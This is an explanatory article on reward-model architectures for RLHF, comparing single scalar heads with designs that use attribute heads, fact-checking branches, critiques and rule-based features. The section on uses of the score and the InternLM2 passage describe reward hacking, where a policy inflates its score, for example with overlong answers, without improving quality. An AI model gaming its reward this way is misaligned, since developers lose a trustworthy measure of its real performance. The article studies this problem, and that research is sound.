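# Reward models built from auxiliary feature models compared with single scalar reward heads

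## How a reward model turns a response into a score

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should reflect how much people would prefer that response. Developers use the number to train language models or rank their outputs, as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use this approach because, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can fairly easily tell which of two answers is better. A network can learn from many of these comparisons and then score responses that no person has read. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers now often reward correct results directly. Reward models remain useful for qualities that are harder to check, such as clarity or tact.

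The standard design converts text to one number with no readable step in between. Other designs first compute auxiliary features, which are any intermediate outputs that inform the final score, such as a written fact-check or a helpfulness score. Nearly all of these designs reuse the standard design's components.

### From text to one number

A pretrained language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Its last layer turns those vectors into predictions of the next token. To get a reward model, engineers remove that last layer and attach a far smaller one that returns a single number, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes. The small layer is the scalar head, and the rest of the network is the backbone. Scoring then takes four steps:

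1. Join the prompt and the response into one sequence of tokens.
2. Run the sequence through the backbone once, which yields a vector for every token.
3. Keep only the vector at the last token, h.
4. Multiply each number in h by a learned weight, add up the products and add a constant. In symbols, score = w·h + b.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the standard recipe discards the outputs at every token except the last, both in training and in use. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) explains that it uses the last token because each token's output in these models depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last output can reflect the whole response.

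If h has 2,048 numbers, as it does in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, a linear head has only 2,049 adjustable parameters. Its weights, w, define one direction, and the score depends only on how far h extends along that direction. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, organises its tools around this fact. The backbone may well represent that a response is rude, or wrong about a date, but that information affects the score only if it lies partly along w.

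Some large reward models still use this design. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes one with a linear head on top of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

The network learns its weights from preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Human annotators or another model can assign the marks. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic evaluator to grade responses to questions of cultural etiquette, then turned the grades into pairs and dropped the ties. Both kinds of mark are relative. Lambert points out that both responses in a pair can be wrong, and the chosen one is then just less wrong than the other.

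Training needs a rule that connects two scores with one verdict. The usual rule goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. If the two responses have scores s₁ and s₂, then

P(first preferred to second) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) = σ(s₁ − s₂)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. Then exp(1.2) is 3.32, exp(0.4) is 1.49, and 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49) comes to 0.69. The model gives the verdict that the annotator actually reached a probability of 69%.

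The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.37. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, which widens the gap between chosen and rejected scores. A tie would give a loss of 0.69 (the logarithm of 2, which only happens to be close to the probability above), and swapping the two scores would give 1.17. The size of the loss gradient on each score is one minus the probability, or 0.31 for this pair. It is 0.5 at a tie and climbs towards 1 as the model gets a pair more badly wrong, so a pair that an annotator mislabelled can strongly affect the scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes the gradient as largest when the two scores are close, which isn't quite right.

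The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no probability, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, and a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own. The loss also doesn't determine how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, treats the procedure as logistic regression on score differences and warns against reading the result as an absolute measurement.

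A preference pair also doesn't show how much better the chosen response was. Lambert reports that Meta's Llama 2 team tried to include this information by subtracting a margin from the score gap in the loss, so that the two scores had to differ more when one response was clearly better. The Llama 3 team removed the margin after seeing diminishing improvements.

### Two uses of the score, and how they go wrong

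The policy is the language model whose responses the reward model scores. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring response. This process does not change the policy's weights.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer raises the probability of responses that scored well, over thousands of batches or more. Left alone, this can end in repeated text or nonsense that happens to score highly, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting policy:

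objective = average score − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single response, the KL estimate is the natural logarithm of the response's current probability divided by its probability before training. If training has made a response 20 times as likely, the estimate is 3.0. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.3, which lowers a score of 1.2 to 0.9.

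Lambert derives the exact form of the best possible policy under this objective. It multiplies each response's probability under the starting policy by exp(score / λ), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. For the two responses in the worked pair, whose scores differ by 0.8, this multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring response by 2.2 when λ is 1 and by about 3,000 when λ is 0.1. When λ is small, a small error in the reward model can therefore become a very large one in the policy.

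Best-of-n sampling also drifts from the original model, but its KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, grows slowly with n. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used up to 405 samples per prompt to reach a divergence of about 5.

Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward model while the real quality of its responses stalls or falls. The best-known example involves length. Annotators often like detailed answers, so the reward model learns from the preference pairs to treat length as a sign of quality, and the policy then learns to write answers much longer than is helpful. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that longer output explained most of the reward gained in the three settings it studied. A reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvements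 from RLHF. In the experiments of *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), responses under plain reinforcement learning grew almost to the model's maximum generation length, and a drift penalty kept them shorter.

Researchers can't detect any of this from the reward model's own score, because that score is itself wrong. In experiments, they often use a gold reward model instead, a stronger reward model that stands in for true human preference, as in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

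### Three places where auxiliary features can enter

A score of 1.2 looks the same whether accuracy earned it or length did. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, gave this as a reason to build the score out of parts that a person can name. There is more than one way to do that, and the differences are easiest to see on a single example. Take a prompt that asks how much rock Apollo 11 brought back from the Moon, and a response that answers 382 kg. The true figure is about 21.5 kg. The standard model handles it like this:

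prompt + response → backbone → h → scalar head → score

In a features-only design, the final score depends on the auxiliary features and on nothing else about the response. With invented numbers:

prompt + response → backbone → helpfulness 0.8, correctness 0.1, clarity 0.9 → weights 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 → score 0.39

The model that Wang and colleagues built uses this design. Its attribute heads are output layers that share a backbone, and each predicts one named quality. A gate, which is a small network that takes only the prompt as input, sets the weight of each quality. The features don't have to be named in advance. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a model that re-expresses the backbone's internal vector as many features, few of them active at once, and computes the score from those. In every features-only design, the response affects the score only through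 the features, so if none of them reflects that 382 kg is wrong, the mistake cannot lower the score.

A features-plus-text design gives the final scorer the features together with the original prompt and response:

prompt + response → fact-checking model writes that the figure should be 21.55 kg → prompt + response + fact-check → backbone → scalar head → score

*Structural Reward Model* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses five side branches, separate models that each add a text to the final scorer's input. The scorer also receives everything a standard reward model does, so the score can still reflect an error that the branches missed. But the design doesn't require the score to depend on the added texts, so a fact-check from one of the branches can have no effect.

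An auxiliary-loss design uses the extra outputs to shape the backbone during training, and may then drop them:

in training: prompt + response → backbone → h → scalar head and attribute heads → errors from both adjust the backbone

in use: prompt + response → backbone → h → scalar head → score

Zhang and colleagues train a model this way by adding the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs to a squared error on attribute ratings. The two datasets need not share any prompts. The researchers expect that training the backbone to predict attributes will produce a better h for the scalar head. For the Apollo response, the trained model outputs one number with no separate rating for correctness, as the standard model does. They also try scoring with only the average of the attribute heads, which makes the same trained network a features-only model. The labels describe how a score is computed, so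 one set of weights can fit more than one label.

### Two meanings of "end to end"

Discussions of reward models often use "end to end" for two different properties without distinguishing them. The first is having a single output, so the model takes in text and returns one number, with nothing else to inspect. The second is that, during training, the preference loss adjusts every part that the score depends on. Five of the models above show that a model can have one property without the other.

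| Model | Outputs besides the final score | Parts that the preference loss trains |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | None | Backbone and scalar head |
| *OR Else* | None | Head only |
| Zhang and colleagues | Attribute scores | Backbone and scalar head |
| Wang and colleagues | Attribute scores | Gate and one scaling factor |
| Liu and colleagues | Written analyses | Final reward model, without the side branches |

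The reward model in *OR Else* has one output, but only its head, with about a million parameters, was trained on the 8,000 preference pairs. The one-billion-parameter backbone stayed fixed, so the model has an end-to-end structure but was not trained end to end. The model of Zhang and colleagues has several outputs, but when its scalar head supplies the score, every part used to compute that score has been trained with the preference loss.

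Attribute heads that feed the final score could be trained the same way, because their outputs change smoothly as the weights change, so the preference loss could pass back through the gate into the heads and the backbone. Wang and colleagues instead held both fixed while training the gate. Presumably one benefit is that a head trained on correctness ratings keeps predicting correctness, rather than whatever would best predict which response is preferred. The heads are still not fully separate from preference training, because their backbone came from an earlier Bradley–Terry reward model that had already learned from preferences.

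The obstacle is more basic when a side branch writes text. The branch picks one word at a time, and a tiny change in its weights either leaves the words unchanged or abruptly swaps one for another, so the preference loss has no useful gradient to pass back to the branch. Liu and colleagues therefore train their branches separately to imitate example analyses that a judge model has approved, and use the preference loss to train only the final reward model. A developer could instead use reinforcement learning to reward the branch when its text leads to the right verdict, but that adds a second round of reinforcement learning just to build the reward model. An argument for letting preferences train the whole network is therefore a reason to avoid the usual text-writing branch, but not attribute heads.

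## The case for one scalar head trained end to end

A scalar head trained end to end can learn from anything in the text that helps predict which response people prefer, without anyone naming the cue in advance. For their cultural reward model, Yuan and colleagues wrote questions from 1,636 cultural norms and kept the relevant norm implicit in each scenario. A designer who wanted one output per norm would need 1,636 outputs, and would still have none for a norm missing from the list. The scalar model needs only pairs in which the more appropriate response is labeled as preferred.

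The advantage has an exact form. Let φ(y) stand for the features that a features-only design computes for a response y, and let g be whatever function combines them into a score. Suppose two responses to the same prompt, y₁ and y₂, have identical features. Then

g(φ(y₁)) = g(φ(y₂))

for every possible g, so the model gives each response a 50% chance of winning however long g trains. If annotators actually prefer y₁ 90% of the time, the lowest average Bradley–Terry loss that any model can reach on this comparison is 0.33. The features-only model can't get below 0.69. The Apollo answers of 382 kg and 21.5 kg could be such a pair for a model that rated only helpfulness and clarity.

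If the features are computed from the backbone's vector h, so that φ = a(h), the features-only score g(a(h)) is also a function of h. A scalar head that can be any function of h can therefore compute every score that the features-only model can, and many others, so its best achievable loss is never higher.

In practice, scalar heads are usually linear, which severely restricts them. A linear head can still match any fixed-weight blend of linear attribute heads. For example, blending three heads with weights 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 gives a single linear head with weights 0.3w₁ + 0.6w₂ + 0.1w₃. But a gate changes the blend from prompt to prompt, and one linear head can match that only if the backbone learns to adjust h to compensate. End-to-end training makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. A more flexible head is another option. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose two layers in *BaseReward*,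 a study of reward models for text and images, after finding that a linear head did worse.

The argument also applies only to features computed from h. A side branch that looks up the Apollo 11 samples can supply a fact that h lacks. A features-plus-text design discards nothing, because the scorer still receives the whole response.

The usual reply is that a larger set of possible functions also contains more spurious ones. Suppose the longer response is also the more accurate one in every training pair. A function that rewards accuracy and one that rewards length both fit these pairs perfectly, so the loss does not favour the first. A features-only model with an output for correctness and none for length is less prone to this mistake, but it can still make it if the people who rated correctness favoured long answers.

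Both points are right, but the information-loss argument is about the best each design could do with unlimited data, while the reply is about what can go wrong with the data a developer actually has. The case for a single head therefore depends on having many preference pairs, including pairs in which a tempting cue points to the wrong response.

### Cheap labels and careful selection

Annotators make one judgement to choose the better of two responses, but ten to rate both on the five attributes in HelpSteer2, a public dataset: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Ratings are easy to convert into a preference, but the five ratings can't be recovered from a preference, so a team training a single head can pool almost any preference data it finds. HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 pairs, while the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on a model from Shanghai AI Laboratory,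 describes a scalar reward model trained on up to 2.4 million.

More pairs don't automatically give a better model, though. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) started with 378,000 pairs from seven public datasets and kept about 80,000. Synthetic conversations from the Magpie series made up 93% of the original pairs. The team ranked these conversations by quality scores from an existing reward model, ArmoRM, and kept the top 30% in mathematics and in coding but only the top 10% of the rest. It kept adversarial safety pairs only if an earlier version of its own reward model already judged them correctly, because training on all of them hurt general judgement more than it helped safety. The final set also had 8,504 pairs in which the rejected response looks well written but contains specific errors, and such pairs teach a model to judge accuracy separately from writing quality.

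ArmoRM, the gated attribute-head model built by Wang and colleagues, chose the preferred response in 59,539 of the final 81,973 pairs (73%), so this single head learned mostly from labels produced by a features-only model. This does not undermine the information-loss argument, but it means the single-head model is not proof that developers can do without hand-picked features.

The same team relied more on human judgement in its next project. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million public pairs and first improved a small part of them over eight rounds. Each round worked like this:

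1. Train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss and test it on pairs that people have verified.
2. For each verified pair that it gets wrong, find up to eight similar pairs in the unverified pool. For pairs that it gets right, find fewer as its confidence rises.
3. Ask several language models to label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.
4. Add the results to the training data.

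These rounds produced about a million pairs. The team then processed the rest without human annotators. It kept pairs whose labels agreed with its best reward model and sent the others to language models. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided another check. About 26 million pairs remained. A wrong label can pass the first filter if the reward model makes the same mistake.

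The team's own tests support the effort. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs failed to improve on the starting model. Another test compared three setups for human annotators. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points with a language model's notes on the task and the qualities of a good answer, and to 3.2 points with search engines and other tools.

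This complicates the claim that preference labels are easy to collect, because a label worth training on may require a search and a written guideline. Those notes also brought named qualities back into the process, although the finished reward model has no outputs for them.

### One pass per response

A scalar model needs one forward pass for each response the policy writes during reinforcement learning. A model that writes out its judgement needs another pass for every token it writes, and it may have to compare responses two at a time. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report from NVIDIA, describes a 235-billion-parameter judge that reasons in writing about every pair of responses to a prompt. With 16 responses, the judge would write 120 comparisons, while a scalar model would need only 16 passes.

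Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained scalar, critique-writing and generative reward models on the same data, and no design performed best on every kind of task. They then focused on the scalar model, largely because its simplicity and efficiency made it easier to use in reinforcement learning.

Separate reward models also take up memory. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* describes training that already used four models of equal size: the policy, a fixed reference copy, a critic that estimates future reward, and the reward model. Meta's Llama 2 team had used separate reward models for conflicting preferences. The InternLM2 team instead trained one model with a single linear output and a different system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) for each kind of task, so the model could judge a poem and a program by different standards. A gate can also vary the standards, but it needs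 named attributes to weigh. The team also added a penalty that grows without limit as a score approaches −5 or 5. The penalty kept the range of scores stable between versions of the reward model, which the Bradley–Terry loss alone doesn't do, so the team didn't have to retune the reinforcement learning each time.

### No list of features to get wrong

A reward model with named features depends on someone's list of what matters. HelpSteer2's list omits tact, so a eulogy could score well for correctness and coherence and still upset the family. A rater could count tact as part of helpfulness, but an attribute that broad is nearly an overall preference score. In fact, the first Skywork project used only the helpfulness rating to decide which HelpSteer2 response counted as chosen.

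*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring rubrics, cites a 2025 proof that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is some true reward function that the criteria miss completely. As the survey describes it, this result seems to count more directly against rubrics and attribute heads than against a learned scalar head, which has no fixed list of criteria. The survey nevertheless uses it to argue that scalar rewards must fail. The result is also a worst-case one, so it doesn't show that a sensible list would miss the preferences people actually have.

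The features can be inaccurate as well as incomplete. Liu, Zeng and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often rated responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those from 70-billion-parameter ones. They suspected a bias in ArmoRM and subtracted 0.1 from the smaller model's ratings. A scalar head can learn the same kind of bias. Its training data also reflects decisions about what counts as good, and those decisions are harder to find afterwards than a list of attributes.

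### Missing facts and missing reasons

A scalar model sees only the prompt and the response and can't look anything up. If the backbone never learned how much rock Apollo 11 brought back, h won't contain the information needed to identify 382 kg as wrong. Training labels can fill some of these gaps. The second Skywork project required annotators to use a search engine for fact-checking tasks, so outside facts reached the reward model through their labels. But labels can't supply facts about events after training, or obscure facts that no training pair covered. This missing knowledge is the most serious weakness in the case for a single head, because more preference data can narrow the gap but never close it. A side branch with access to a search engine can check the fact when the response arrives.

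The other common objection is that the score comes with no explanation. Zhang, Yang and colleagues themselves compare the design to a "black box". When the model prefers a wrong answer, the developer needs separate tools to find out why. Written judgements are easier to read, but they aren't necessarily trustworthy. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) criticises existing methods for rewarding a correct final verdict and expecting good reasoning to follow.

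A developer can sometimes fix a flaw in a reward model without knowing how the model represents it. After each round of reinforcement learning, the InternLM2 team looked for new reward hacking and built preference pairs from early and late responses that showed the pattern. By the team's account, 20 to 100 such pairs were enough to largely prevent it, though this method works only for patterns that somebody notices.

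### Where developers still use scalar reward models

Several developers have recently replaced scalar reward models in their main training runs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping them for tasks that a program can't easily check. The policy itself now acts as the judge, using rubric-based data, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. The stated reason is that scalar models need extensive human annotation, while this method needs only a small, varied set. The report gives no side-by-side figures for that claim, but the reasoning challenges the argument that scalar heads are preferable because their labels are cheaper. One overall verdict costs less than ten attribute ratings, but a capable language model may need very few of either, which would make the saving small.

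NVIDIA made a similar change. The first Nemotron-Cascade used a 72-billion-parameter scalar model, and its successor uses the written comparisons described above. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), another NVIDIA report, justifies the choice with earlier research in which generative reward models generalised better than Bradley–Terry models, which lowers the risk of reward hacking. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, uses a generative model to compare each response with a fixed reference answer, and a rubric-based judge for research reports. StepFun still converts the comparison into a scalar reward, a Bradley–Terry win rate.

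*GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from Zhipu AI, describes a combination of fixed rules, generative reward models and "outcome reward models". The outcome models are presumably scalar, though the report doesn't describe their architecture. The report says they train the policy efficiently and give less noisy scores but are easier to hack, while the generative models resist hacking better but vary more. All of these developers release their models' weights, and companies that publish less may do something different.

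A generative reward model can replace the scalar head without writing out its reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained four-billion-parameter judges either to answer immediately or to reason first, and the judges that answered immediately produced the better policy at its peak.

Scalar models remain in use in research and in specialised work, where a small model that needs little compute to score responses is attractive. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) uses an eight-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model as the reward in its experiments on overlong answers. In 2026, Yuan and colleagues trained scalar models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters for cultural etiquette. When they used a general-purpose Skywork model as the reward instead, scores on one of their benchmarks fell by about half for two of the three policies. A scalar head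 can use any cue in the text, but it needs preference pairs to learn which cues matter.

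## The case for separate models that write or score features

When a scalar reward model lacks the facts it needs to score a response, one remedy is to have a second model check the response and pass its findings to the scorer as features. Researchers have tried several versions of this since 2023, with features written as text or expressed as numbers. The final score may depend on the features alone or on the response as well.

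### Five branches and one scorer

The Structural Reward Model passes on text. Liu and colleagues presented it in November 2025 in the industry track of EMNLP, a conference on language processing, with search and recommendation companies in mind. Five side branches each read the prompt and the response and write something about them:

- The semantic branch describes the themes of the response and how well they fit the prompt.
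- The entity branch adds background on the people, products and things mentioned, using a knowledge graph (a database of entities and the relations between them).
- The fact-checking branch writes whether the claims in the response agree with known facts.
- The style branch compares the tone and wording of the response with those of the prompt.
- The quality branch comments on variety and creativity, and flags repetition.

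The team arrived at these five by repeatedly training a reward model on part of its data, testing it on the rest, and sorting the bad cases by cause. In its tally of industrial defects, 38.7% were semantic mismatches, such as failing to connect "portable charger" with "power bank". Missing background knowledge accounted for 22.1%, factual errors for 15.4%, repetition for 13.2% and the wrong tone for 9.8%. Starting from observed failures partly answers the complaint that named features are just someone's guess about what matters. But these failures come from one kind of business, and a team scoring a different kind of text, such as eulogies, would find different mistakes and need different branches.

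Each branch starts as LLaMA3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta. The team fine-tunes it with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Collect candidates. For a prompt p and a response r, sample several texts a that could serve as, say, a fact-check.
2. Filter them. A judge model J reads all three and returns a quality score between 0 and 1, q = J(p, r, a). The text stays in the training set only if q ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold fixed in advance.
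3. Train each branch by maximum likelihood, which means raising the probability that it assigns to the approved texts. For branch i, with weights φᵢ, the loss is Lᵢ(φᵢ) = −average of log P(a | p, r; φᵢ).
4. Run the trained branches on both responses in a preference pair and append their texts, t₁ to t₅. The new input is x = p ⊕ r ⊕ t₁ ⊕ t₂ ⊕ t₃ ⊕ t₄ ⊕ t₅, where ⊕ joins one text to the end of another.
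5. Train the final reward model, with weights θ, to score these longer inputs. The score is s = RM(x; θ), and the loss is the usual Bradley–Terry one, L(θ) = −average of log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected).

The gradient of the last loss reaches every weight in θ, including those that turn the branches' words into vectors. It doesn't pass back through the words to the branches, so φ₁ to φ₅ stay as they were after step 3. Training on preferences can therefore change how much the scorer relies on the fact-checking branch, but it can't improve that branch's fact-checking.

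The branches learn from the judge's approval instead. The judge in step 2 isn't given people's preferences between the responses, so it can approve a text that is accurate and well written but doesn't help rank the pair. Keeping the branches' training separate from preference training probably has some benefit, because preference training then can't turn the fact-checks into a code that only the scorer can decode.

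A judge's approval is also a weaker test than agreement with people. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a way to measure that agreement for reward models that write a critique before choosing between two responses. GPT-5.5 turns an annotator's written feedback into a checklist of three to seven points, extracts the claims from the model's critique, and matches the two lists one to one. The score is 2M / (a + h), where M is the total strength of the matches, a is the number of claims in the critique and h is the number of points on the checklist. A critique that makes five claims and fully matches three of four human points would score 6/9, or 0.67. The score is lower if the critique misses human points or adds extra ones. Liu and colleagues describe no comparable check of their branch texts against human ones.

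Their description also has two inconsistencies that would matter to anyone rebuilding the model. They call the judge a LLaMA3-8B model, but they also label it o1 and link to OpenAI's page for o1, a far more capable reasoning model. If the judge is LLaMA3-8B, the branches are trained on texts approved by a model no stronger than they are. In the main text, the semantic branch is a LLaMA3-8B text generator like the other branches, but in the appendix it is a fine-tuned sentence-BERT, a network that turns a text into a single vector. The sentence-BERT version outputs the cosine similarity between the prompt's vector and the response's, a number that step 3 can't train a model to produce.

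A smaller conflict is about timing. In the appendix, the branches and the main reward model run in parallel, but in step 4 the main model can't start until the branches have finished writing. Any claim about the design's speed depends on which version the team measured.

### The caffeine example

Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect of the branches with a prompt about the health effects of daily caffeine. The preferred response describes possible benefits of a moderate intake, 300 to 400 mg a day, and cites recent research. The rejected response blames coffee for heart disease and bone loss, based on a 1995 study. The two scores in each row below come from Liu and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from those scores with the Bradley–Terry formula.

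| Reward model | Preferred response | Rejected response | Probability of the right verdict | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without branches | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| With branches | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

With the branches, the model goes from slightly favouring the wrong response to favouring the right one with 64% probability, which is less dramatic than the raw scores suggest. But every score the team prints lies between 0 and 1. If the model can't score outside that range, the largest possible gap is 1 and the highest possible probability is 73%, so 64% would be fairly close to the maximum.

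It's harder to work out what the branches contributed. The team's table has columns for the model without and with branches, but it prints branch outputs in both. The "without" column contains a warning about an outdated study and a failed fact-check, which notes that the study was later retracted. The "with" column contains a passed fact-check. These comments would make sense if the first set describes the rejected response and the second describes the preferred one. The columns would then compare responses for the comments but models for the scores.

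On that reading, the style and quality branches wrote the same comments about both responses, so their comments could not help the scorer tell the responses apart. The entity branch supplied a drawback of coffee for the rejected response and a benefit for the preferred one. A plain lookup of "coffee" would presumably return both facts for each response, so the branch may have been repeating the slant of the response it was reading. The remaining comments that distinguished the responses came from the semantic branch, which flagged the old date, and the fact-checking branch, which flagged the retraction.

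The rejected response cites a "Journal of Old Medicine", so the whole case may be an invented illustration. The Apollo example in the team's overview diagram has a similar mix-up. The diagram marks the response that claims 382 kg as passing the fact-check, and attaches the correction to 21.55 kg to the other response, which gives no weight as printed. Both examples explain the idea adequately, but neither is good evidence that the branches work. Liu and colleagues rely on benchmark scores and the policies they trained to show that.

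### Thirteen questions and a weighted sum

In an earlier design, the final scorer does not receive the response itself. *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) uses a general-purpose language model, either GPT-3.5 or the three-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL, to answer 13 separate questions about each response, such as whether it is helpful, factually correct, easy to read and detailed enough. The model answers each question with only a number from 1 to 10. Questions about faults are scored in reverse, so a 10 for bias means no bias. The team added response length as a fourteenth feature because it helped on one of its two datasets.

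Nobody trains the model that gives the ratings. The only thing that learns from preferences is a set of 14 weights, λ₁ to λ₁₄. The team first rescales each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training data, then computes

score(y) = λ₁r₁(y) + λ₂r₂(y) + … + λ₁₄r₁₄(y)

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(score(y₁) − score(y₂))

where rᵢ(y) is the rescaled rating of response y on feature i. Go and colleagues call this logistic regression on feature differences. It is also the Bradley–Terry model from the standard design, with a 14-term sum where the neural network used to be. A penalty on large weights keeps unimportant features from having much influence.

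The ratings and weights that the team published make it possible to follow a verdict by hand. One prompt asks what a person can create with Java programming. The first response explains that Java is a language for creating applications that run on a computer, and the second is the single word "Robots". For five of the 14 features, with GPT-3.5 as the rater:

| Feature | Java explanation | "Robots" | Weight | Contribution to the gap |
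|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.246 | 0.17 |
| Readability | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0.184 | 0.00 |
| Enough detail | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.235 | 0.23 |
| Factuality | 1.690 | −0.569 | 0.187 | 0.42 |
| Considers context | 2.117 | −0.239 | 0.043 | 0.10 |

The contributions add up to about 0.93, which on its own gives the first response a 72% chance of winning. A scalar head's score can't be broken down this way because it is a sum over thousands of unnamed numbers.

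The example also shows a weakness. Factuality accounts for almost half of the gap, even though "Robots" is a true but low-effort answer, since people can program robots in Java. GPT-3.5 seems to have given it a lower factuality score because it was a bad answer in general. Go and colleagues found that most of their features correlate positively, as you would expect if a general impression of quality affects every rating.

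The team's main argument for the design is that it restricts what preference training can learn. Fourteen weights on features that people chose for being meaningful have little capacity to fit accidental patterns in the training data, and in the team's tests the models were more robust than a standard reward model under best-of-n sampling. The drawback is that the design loses information, as every features-only design does.

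Another problem with a weighted sum with fixed weights is that no single feature can rule out a response. In the examples that Go and colleagues print, factuality ranges from −0.851 to 1.690. After weighting, moving from the bottom of that range to the top adds only 0.48 points to the total score, enough to raise a response's predicted chance of being preferred from 50% to 62%. A dangerously false medical answer would lose other points too, since its helpfulness rating should also fall. But the weights are the same for a medical question as for a poem, even though accuracy matters much more for the medical question.

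The researchers chose the 13 questions using their own judgement. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic search instead, on the same two datasets. GPT-4o compares each of 1,000 preferred responses with a few others and proposes features that set it apart. The pipeline groups near-duplicate features and drops any that appear in fewer than 5% of responses. It then adds features one at a time, each time picking the one that most helps a smaller language model predict the text of the responses. Finally, GPT-4 rates responses on up to 50 of these features, and a regression learns the weights as before.

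The search compares preferred responses with one another, not with rejected ones. Bravansky and colleagues call it unsupervised and argue that it avoids biases that can arise when human reward signals guide the choice of features. But human labels still determine which responses the search uses, so some of those biases could enter that way. Without rejected responses, the pipeline finds features that describe good responses well, but those features may not distinguish them from bad ones. A serious fault that rarely appears in preferred responses, such as a dangerous drug dose, could fall below the 5% cutoff and be excluded.

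### Critiques, rules and checks

Three related designs differ mainly in what they use to compute the final score. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) use a single model to write a critique of a response and then score the response. The model keeps the output layer that predicts the next word and adds a scalar head, which reads the prompt, the response and the critique. The researchers argue that a standard reward model has to reach its score in one pass through the network, whereas a model that writes a critique first can work through the problem in steps.

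Training starts with example critiques from a much larger model, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The smaller model learns to imitate them, then writes new critiques for the whole dataset, and these replace the originals. The last stage trains everything on

total loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ × critique-writing loss

where λ sets how much the writing counts. Replacing the critiques matters because the scalar head will only ever see the model's own critiques in use. If it had trained on the larger model's, it might learn to rely on a quality of analysis that the smaller model can't produce. As in the Structural Reward Model, the preference gradient can't pass back through the words of a critique. But here the writer and the scorer share a backbone, so preference training does change the writer indirectly, and the second term in the loss is there partly to stop the model from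 forgetting how to write critiques. The model can also write several critiques of the same response and average the resulting scores, which reduces the damage from one bad critique.

*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) enriched preference data with critiques from separate language models, ranging from a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo. Later work has often dropped the scalar head. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes generative reward models that give their verdict in the text they write, for example by stating that one response is better than the other. One of them, DeepSeek-GRM, also writes its own scoring principles, so the list of features is not fixed before it receives the prompt.

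OpenAI's version passes on graded yes-or-no statements. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted a chatbot that declines dangerous requests briefly and politely but still answers harmless ones. They broke this policy into propositions such as "contains a short apology" and "is judgmental". A grader, which is itself a large language model, reads the prompt and response and answers yes or no to each one, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a feature. The total reward is

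R_total = R_base + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where R_base is the score of an ordinary reward model trained for helpfulness and φ₁ to φ_N are the features. There are 18 to 23 of them, depending on whether the right behaviour is to refuse firmly, refuse gently or comply.

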